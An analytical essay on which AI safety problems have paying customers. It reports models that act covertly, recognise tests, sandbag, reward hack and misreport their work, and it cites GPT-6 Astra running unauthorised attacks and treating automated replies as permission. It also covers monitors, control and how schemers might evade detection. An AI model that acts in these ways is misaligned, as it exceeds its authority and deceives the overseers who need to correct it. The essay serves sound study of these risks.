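A developer can also train against hidden misbehaviour directly. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI tried this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025). A model schemes when it appears to comply but covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The researchers could not measure scheming directly, so they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

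Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of principles against covert action before doing a task. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

These improvements are large, but the models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

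A model that gets better at recognising tests can score better on them without changing its behaviour in real situations. Suppose it acts covertly in 13% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it starts to recognise 90% of tests, its measured rate falls to 1.3%. For the rate to fall to 0.4%, it would have to recognise about 97% of tests, which is a lot, so some of the improvement is probably real. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and its written reasoning alone is not enough to tell how often this happens.

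Even the researchers who designed the training could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use, which makes such training hard to sell.

### A newer model with fewer visible faults

Developers repair many faults at once when they train a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's new flagship with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The models differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled experiment, but the comparison shows what happened to visible and less visible faults in a commercial product.

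The visible faults declined from Sol to Astra. In simulated office work designed to provoke mistakes, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the confirmation rules that users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misreported its work about four times as often as Astra.

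Astra also did better than Sol on some faults that customers would rarely see. OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an improper shortcut in them. Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not designed training exercises to match this test, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If that training caused the improvement, its effect carried over to a new situation.

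AISI found the opposite pattern in its own simulated hacking exercises. Astra completed an attack on other people's software outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the models could not reach real systems.

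A customer who had read only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to do better on AISI's test. Several things could explain why it did worse:

- *Skill.* AISI's figures count completed attacks. A weaker model may be just as willing to attack but less able to finish.
- *Simulation.* Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the result says little about real use.
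- *Narrow training.* Astra may have learned to avoid the improper actions that OpenAI penalised without learning to respect limits in general.

The evidence does not show which explanation is right. The second would be reassuring, but models can be wrong about what is simulated. AISI disclosed that during one of its evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack on real people and organisations.

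Clear instructions help a great deal. In AISI results that OpenAI published with the model, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when it wasn't told whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. A business can write such instructions if it anticipates the danger.

Astra also often asked permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra had learned to ask before acting, as customers want, but not to wait reliably for a person's answer.

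Other changes in Astra would be almost impossible for a customer to see. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both models and found 73 cases of serious misbehaviour with Sol and 34 with Astra. But Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This awareness does not seem to explain the drop in misbehaviour, because serious cases were still about 57% less common with Astra when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs. Warnings about searching for credentials became more frequent, though. Such a search preceded the deletion of PocketOS's database.

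Astra's written reasoning has also become less useful to OpenAI's monitors, because it less often contains evidence of misbehaviour. Apollo Research tested the model before its release and found little deception, but warned that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment because the model was highly aware of being tested and the time available was short. OpenAI was therefore selling a model that made fewer visible mistakes but was harder to check for hidden ones.

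### Agents that repair alignment failures

If fixing visible failures does not reliably fix hidden ones, somebody has to work on the hidden ones separately. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this work. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

They chose ten failures that public tests already measured, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each failure, they picked a small open-weight model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and gave the repair job to five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The work went as follows:

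1. Other agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Each of the five agents proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the agent's code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could read it.
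6. The agents tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each failure had three to five tests. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. The program combined the shares closed on each test using a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every test to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

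The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-ranked methods also improved results on an extra test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer, open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the repaired models did better on almost every failure.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

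The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The agents tried roughly 150 methods and learned from each result, while the human experts submitted an idea once and could not revise it. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck. The study therefore does not show that agents have better ideas than experts, though giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

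The cost probably matters more than the contest. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, plus the chips for training. A small donor could afford that, as could a developer expecting only a modest commercial benefit.

In an early test on a commercial model, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This was impressive for only about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the score covers only those ten failures.

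Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Which of the ten a customer would notice

Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests could measure and did not ask whether customers cared about them. The last column below is therefore a judgement based on what buyers can usually observe.

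| Failure | Behaviour the tests penalised | Would a customer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | Often, by checking the source |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wanted | Often, when the software breaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it reads | Usually once data or money is missing |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Usually once somebody complains |
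| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Sometimes, when the answer proves wrong |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | Sometimes, but many users like it |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group affect the answer | Rarely from a single answer |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | Rarely, because the user wanted the help |
| Deception | Saying what it privately knows to be false | Rarely as deception, since a lie looks like an error |
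| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps for an unneeded advantage | Hardly ever, if the steps are covert |

The agents made progress on failures throughout the table, so automation can help with failures that customers do not notice. But the agents worked on each failure separately, so the main experiment provides no evidence that fixing hallucinations would also make a model less inclined to seek power. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one failure can make another worse. When their agents worked on all ten failures together for the Opus test, the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

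A repair may not even carry over to other tests of the same failure. When agents optimised for one test, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that responds to a single complaint, or trains for a single customer's acceptance test, could easily have the same problem.

### The need for a measurable target

The method depends on a score, because without one the agents cannot tell a good idea from a bad one. Anthropic's earlier experiment with agents on weak supervision also relied on a score. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that researchers can already measure. They point out that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a test, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive.

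*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a further danger for work without a reliable score. Agents could produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other agents catch, and the developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to cause harm. The paper presents an argument, not an experimental result, but the argument fits the case of the artificial documents, where most of the available checks indicated success.

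If an agent can make a repair for about a thousand dollars once a good test exists, good tests become scarcer than repairs. Customers will help produce tests for failures that annoy them, because their complaints provide examples. For covert failures, somebody has to invent realistic situations and make sure the model does not recognise them as tests. A donor who wants to use safety automation may therefore do better to pay for tests than for repairs.

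### What a safety score measures

A test is a useful target only if its score measures safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety tests with their general capability, and many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capability. On such a test, a developer can report progress on safety just by training a more capable model. Customers already pay for more capable models, so a high score is no evidence of extra safety work.

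Those tests are still useful despite this finding. If more capable models do make fewer false claims, people benefit whatever the cause. But money spent on raising such a score may pay for safety improvements that would have happened anyway.

Later work suggests that the pattern depends heavily on the test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through four tests of agent safety. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. A measure that weights safe and unsafe cases equally had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, where 1 means an identical ranking. The share of safe cases that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge.

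R-Judge's headline score has a stranger fault. If a fraction π of the cases are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

2π / (1 + π)

A model that called every case unsafe would score 0.69, because 52.7% of the cases are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some degree. An automated researcher that optimised for this score alone might teach a model to call everything unsafe.

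*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 tests and found that those meant to measure the same capability generally ranked models similarly, while those meant to measure the same aspect of safety did not. The safety tests may still be sound, since a single aspect of safety can include several unrelated qualities. But a firm that chooses an agent by a single safety score may get one that is safe in a different way than the firm wants.

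Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved worse in invented scenarios that gave them the chance to blackmail somebody or leak information (−0.44). Among these models, a customer who chose a model for its customer-service performance would have tended to get one more likely to blackmail or leak. The sample was small, the models are now old, and the analysis was exploratory, so the second correlation could easily change with newer models.

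## Which safety problems have a paying customer

Fixing the faults that customers notice does not reliably fix the others, so somebody has to pay to fix each safety problem separately. The table below applies the four conditions for finding a customer: the payer sees the failure (visibility), bears the loss (incidence), can measure what a purchase achieves (measurability) and survives the failure to learn from it (survivability). For several problems, the payer pays for only part of the work.

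| Problem | Main payer | Condition that fails | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reliability | Users and businesses, through the price of the agent | None | Firm that it saves buyers money, weaker on how much extra they pay |
| Destructive actions | Businesses and their hosting companies | None, though backups are a cheaper fix | Firm for backups and deletion delays, thin for better judgment in the model |
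| Prompt injection | Businesses | Measurability | Firm that buyers pay, weak that they get good protection |
| Jailbreaks for smaller-scale misuse | Developers, and businesses with public chatbots | Incidence, when the victims are strangers | Moderate |
| Jailbreaks for mass-casualty weapons | Developers and governments | Incidence and survivability | Moderate, since developers protect their models very unequally |
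| Flattery | Developers, mostly after public complaints | Visibility, and many users like it | Firm in experiments, but participants bought nothing |
| Reward hacking | Businesses and developers | Visibility, on work that is hard to check | Firm that it persists, moderate on how far repairs spread |
| Hidden underperformance on tests | Developers, if it hides a skill they could sell | Visibility and measurability | Thin |
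| Scheming | Developers and donors | Visibility, measurability and often incidence | Mostly laboratory experiments |
| Oversight of systems more able than their overseers | Developers | Measurability | Thin, since the most promising result transferred poorly |
| Loss of control | Governments and donors | All four | Mostly reasoning |

### Problems that customers pay to solve

Everyday reliability is the clearest case, because customers who give agents long tasks keep running into the same faults. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early on large tasks and claimed to have finished. The models also played down problems, and on very hard tasks they quite often cheated without making this clear. Redwood Research gives about a 70% chance that such behaviour will be much rarer within a year, and about a 45% chance that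 it will have virtually disappeared.

These are mainly one researcher's impressions from unusually difficult work. However, in a reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to its mood but not to its particular claims.

Customers also pay for protection against destructive actions by agents, but they mainly buy backups and deletion delays, which don't change the agent's judgment. They spend a lot on filters against prompt injection too, but they have trouble telling good filters from bad ones, so how much they spend is a poor measure of how safe they are.

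Businesses have less reason to pay to prevent jailbreaks, because the victims are often strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that help people make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product.

Developers and governments have to pay for most protection against mass-casualty misuse. The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 showed how quickly a government can make a developer care about a jailbreak.

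### Faults that are easy to hide

Customers pay to stop reward hacking only where they can see it. Suppose an agent cheats 100 times a month and customers notice 80 of those cases. The developer then trains the agent until customers notice only 8. If the training eliminated the other 72 cases, the agent now cheats 28 times a month, including the 20 cases customers never noticed. But if the agent learned to hide 20 of those 72, it still cheats 48 times. Complaints fall by 90% either way, so the developer may not know which happened.

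*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* warns that models may come to understand which misbehaviour people can detect and learn to misbehave where people can't detect it. Even obvious cheating has been hard to remove. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay by a writer comparatively optimistic about alignment, still describes frequent reward hacking by current models.

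Using another AI system to check the work helps, but not enough. Redwood Research found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. Runs that cheated and overstated their results could look better to the reviewer despite accomplishing less.

A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer's interest in detecting this depends on what the test measures. If a model hides some of its programming ability, the developer loses sales and will pay to bring that ability out. But if it hides an ability to help with biological weapons, the low score makes the model easier to release, so the developer has a commercial reason to accept the score unless its own policy or a government requires a closer look.

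A fix for flattery is hard to sell because many customers enjoy being flattered. A developer has a reason to remove enough flattery to avoid a scandal, but may lose users if it removes more.

Overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their overseers starts as an ordinary business problem. Firms already have more AI-written code than their staff can review, and they would pay for a method that let reviewers judge work they couldn't have done themselves. A seller can demonstrate such a method on tasks with known answers, but has no good way to show that it works on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer, which is where buyers need it most. Redwood Research thinks models will very likely keep overselling their work on such tasks.

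### Why the gravest problems lack customers

No buyer has yet suffered a catastrophe because a model escaped human control, so businesses cannot use past losses to decide what to spend on prevention, as they can with fires. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) focuses on incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and nobody should want to wait for such incidents to find out what prevention is worth.

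The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

A scheming model and a well-behaved one can also look alike at the time of purchase. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is scheming. A well-behaved model passes a certain safety test 99% of the time, and a scheming model, which often recognises the test, passes 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is scheming after it passes is

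(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8%

The buyer has learned almost nothing, so it has little reason to pay for the test. If scheming models passed only 10% of the time, the chance that a model that passed was scheming would fall to about 0.5%, and the test would be well worth buying. But to prove that its test was this accurate, a seller would need to try it on scheming models, and researchers mostly have artificial ones that they trained to misbehave.

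Competition for customers could even favour schemers. Developers prefer training methods that produce models which behave well in use, but Redwood Research points out that a schemer may also behave well, to avoid suspicion. A developer that selects for good behaviour may therefore select a schemer as readily as an aligned model.

Even a buyer that knew the risk would have little reason to pay to reduce it, because most of the loss would fall on other people. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss was $10 billion. A business that would bear a millionth of the damage has an expected loss of $10,000. If it provides a thousandth of the developer's revenue, and switching to a perfectly safe supplier would cut the total risk by a thousandth, the switch is worth only $10 to it, too little to justify the trouble.

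Investors have more at stake than customers do, but their interests are also narrower than the public's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that the filing treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic and does not count the harm its products could do to everyone else.

A company bears some of the harm from safety failures, even when a rival causes them. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic therefore has some commercial interest in its rivals' safety. But it can do little to make their models safer except give its methods away, so the public-good problem remains.

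Finally, customers and investors mostly punish suppliers after something goes wrong, when customers leave and share prices fall. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no customers left to switch to another supplier. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's securities, writing that the stock and the bond "perform identically" if AI kills everyone. An investor who correctly predicts human extinction can't profit from the prediction, so share prices may not reflect the danger even if investors understand it.

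Smaller accidents might lead companies to spend more on safety before a catastrophe happens. OpenAI spent more on monitoring after its models hacked into Hugging Face. If a catastrophe would have the same causes as that intrusion, money spent on preventing another intrusion also gives some protection against the catastrophe. This is a good reason to take small accidents seriously, but learning from them doesn't help with a model that waits for a better opportunity.

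### The case that alignment pays

The best argument that companies will pay for alignment is that they won't be able to sell their most powerful systems without it. Aschenbrenner argues in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023) that even a developer that only wants to beat its rivals should invest heavily in alignment.

Aschenbrenner starts from the public response to covid. In February 2020, society seemed to be ignoring the virus, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He expects an equally intense response to AI as it becomes more powerful. He thinks journalists, employees, company boards and national security officials would not let a company deploy a system that was widely believed to have, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

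Developers would then need an alignment method good enough to convince almost everyone. Existing methods rely on human supervision, which fails once people can no longer follow what a system is doing. Developers could therefore build such a system but couldn't deploy it until they solved alignment.

The commercial argument for alignment applies even to buyers who don't worry about extinction, because a company could hardly deploy a model across the economy if it couldn't ensure that the model obeyed the law. Aschenbrenner argues that even if misalignment would block deployment in only half of all possible futures, solving alignment would still be "incredibly commercially valuable".

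Others argue that misalignment is already limiting sales. A business that automates office work wants an agent that follows instructions and reports honestly, whereas a chatbot company may profit from flattering its users. Developers have also put much more effort into performance than into alignment, so the easiest remaining improvements may be in alignment. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view, because the model's main faults were that it exceeded its authorisation and described its own work inaccurately.

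Events since 2023 support part of Aschenbrenner's prediction. Governments have restricted a model, opened investigations and passed audit laws, and companies have paused training. But nobody has yet required a convincing solution to alignment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though Apollo Research warned that its tests could establish little. The accord six companies signed at the White House is voluntary. So far, governments and companies have reacted mainly to visible incidents and known dangers.

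### Paying for the appearance of alignment

Even if society demands alignment, companies may supply something that only looks like it. Suppose a new model would earn $50 billion, and there is a 50% chance that regulators will block it unless the developer convinces them it is aligned, so convincing them is worth $25 billion. A method that really aligns the model costs $10 billion, and one that only gets it through every known test costs $1 billion. If regulators can't tell the difference, the developer gains $15 billion from the real solution and $24 billion from the imitation.

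The developer may choose the cheaper method because it sincerely believes that a model which passes every test is aligned. Ordinary customers create the same incentive, since they pay for agents that appear to do what they want and can only sometimes check whether the agents actually do it.

Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest where good tests exist. If outsiders could reliably detect an imitation, the $1 billion method would be worthless and the developer would have to pay for the real one. A donor or government that funds better tests may get developers to spend much more of their own money on alignment.

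Aschenbrenner warns in a footnote that if alignment methods became a major competitive advantage, developers might keep them as trade secrets, and their rivals' models would be no safer.

### Safety start-ups

Companies other than AI developers can also profit from safety. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that some products are profitable today and will also make much more advanced systems safer. He runs Apollo Research, which sells such products, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though he also knows the research well.

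He names five promising fields: automated evaluations, tools for monitoring and controlling agents, interpretability, red-teaming and computer security. He argues that today's tools should still work on the first AI systems able to automate AI research, because those systems will probably resemble today's. He also argues that ordinary safety problems overlap with the most serious ones. For example, access controls that keep out a dishonest employee should also restrict a misaligned model.

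The market could be large. Hobbhahn suggests using the computer security market as a guide, and he estimates that it is about 5–10% of the size of the IT market. Customers paid Anthropic about $35 billion in the year to September 2026. If they spent an amount equal to 5–10% of that on making its models safe to use, safety companies would earn $1.75 billion to $3.5 billion a year from Anthropic's customers alone.

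Safety companies can also raise venture capital, which is far more plentiful than grants. Poor sales quickly show them when nobody wants their product, whereas a nonprofit can spend years on something that impresses its donors but that nobody uses. Once a good monitor is on sale, a government can require firms to have one.

Hobbhahn expects that developers or safety companies could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. A company with paying customers could afford that more easily than most nonprofits.

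The comparison with computer security also shows a weakness in the argument. Businesses could spend heavily on defences against threats such as prompt injection without funding much research on models whose own aims are wrong.

Profit can also change what a company works on. A start-up might sell a monitor that looks for both data leaks and scheming. Customers renew their contracts if it catches leaks, but they never find out whether it would catch a scheming model. Each new engineer therefore brings in more money by working on leak detection. After a few years, the company may be a good security business that does almost no work on scheming, though nobody decided to abandon it.

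Hobbhahn acknowledges that start-ups can get "pulled sideways" towards short-term profit and that many kinds of safety work would not benefit from having to be profitable. A longer version of *The case for AGI safety products* adds that the argument for such products is less clear for superintelligence. That version covers systems that can automate safety research, including projects that would take a human expert six months or longer, and mostly leaves out loss of control over systems far beyond that level.

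Apollo itself is an early test of this demand. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, and it planned to sell first to the companies most advanced in building or using agents, then to a broader market (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes Watcher, its monitoring tool for coding agents, and pilot projects with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo attacked OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which checks its coding agent's actions, and found vulnerabilities that the two companies are working to fix.

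It is too early to call Apollo a commercial success, because a pilot does not show that its business is growing. Its early work with the two developers has kept it close to frontier safety problems, which is encouraging. But a company that depends on a few developers may hesitate to criticise them. Apollo's published warning about Astra suggests that it has not held back so far.

Anthropic is a much larger test of whether a company founded partly for safety keeps its aims. Under commercial pressure, it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, but it kept its two limits on military use and lost government business as a result. One company is too small a sample to show what usually happens.

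### The developer as its own customer

A developer that runs thousands of agents has its own reasons to worry about scheming. Anthropic wrote on its alignment research blog that a developer that cannot trust its agents will at best face "enormous opportunity costs" because it cannot use its best tools freely. At worst, it will trust the agents anyway and fail to notice that they are sabotaging its work.

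Suppose a developer's agents could do research worth $10 billion a year, but the developer keeps them off half of that work for fear of sabotage. A reliable way to detect sabotage would then be worth up to $5 billion a year to the developer, whereas the business in the earlier example has only $10 at stake.

The developer can also see the problem more easily than other customers can, because it controls the training, can study the model's internals and can watch its agents at work every day. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's latest monitor performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. OpenAI cautioned that the test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

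This demand is already large. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the work, so a developer that runs $1 billion of monitored work would pay another $200 million, or $600 million if it tripled the work. No other source of money for detecting misaligned agents grows so directly with automation. But monitoring may become cheaper, as Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers did, and the developer could then spend less without being less safe.

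But the developer's demand is weaker where safety research itself is at risk. If agents secretly do poor capability work, the next model will be less capable, and the developer will see this in its scores and sales. The developer may not lose anything it can notice, however, if they secretly do poor safety research. Anthropic's reward hacking experiment produced this kind of sabotage, and a researcher who was not looking for it could easily accept a slightly worse safety tool.

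Redwood Research expects the gap to widen as models become more capable. It expects developers to fix the faults that matter most commercially, while the remaining faults do more damage to safety research, much of which is hard to check. The damage could also last. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

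A developer could choose to pay for more safety than its own work requires. According to Anthropic's filing, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. The trust could appoint directors who favour such spending. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust, and sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

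### Governments, donors and staff

Governments pay for evaluations that customers would not order, such as those by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Government Accountability Office. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* calls public grants "essential" for exploratory safety research.

Total government spending on testing AI models is hard to estimate. Automation should let a fixed budget buy more tests, since agents can design and run many. But legislators set the budget, and it does not rise automatically when companies run more agents. Governments also need access to the models, and they usually get it through the developer's voluntary agreement.

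Donors currently spend little compared with developers. METR announced $71 million of new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Anthropic spent about $69 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Part of the gap exists because METR's work needs far less computing than building and selling models does.

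Donations could soon rise. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund.

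KSL also cites an estimate that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would provide $370 million a year, more than two and a half times METR's recent rate of new commitments.

This money should grow with automation if automation raises the value of AI companies. But it may arrive too late for the next few generations of models, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The new donors may also prefer causes such as global health or animal welfare, and a fall in AI share prices would shrink their donations. Some donors might be reluctant to fund safety work that could slow Anthropic down and so reduce the value of the shares they plan to give away.

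Committed staff also support safety by taking lower salaries, giving up shares or risking their jobs. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) refers to an Anthropic researcher who quit in September and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". A resignation can embarrass a company and deprive it of someone it needs, but it does not fund research.

Staff at AI companies have considerable leverage while skilled researchers are scarce. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz, or one for every $6.6 million of annual revenue. Automation will probably weaken that leverage. If agents can do most of the research, a company loses less when a researcher resigns and can more easily continue a project that its staff refuse to work on.
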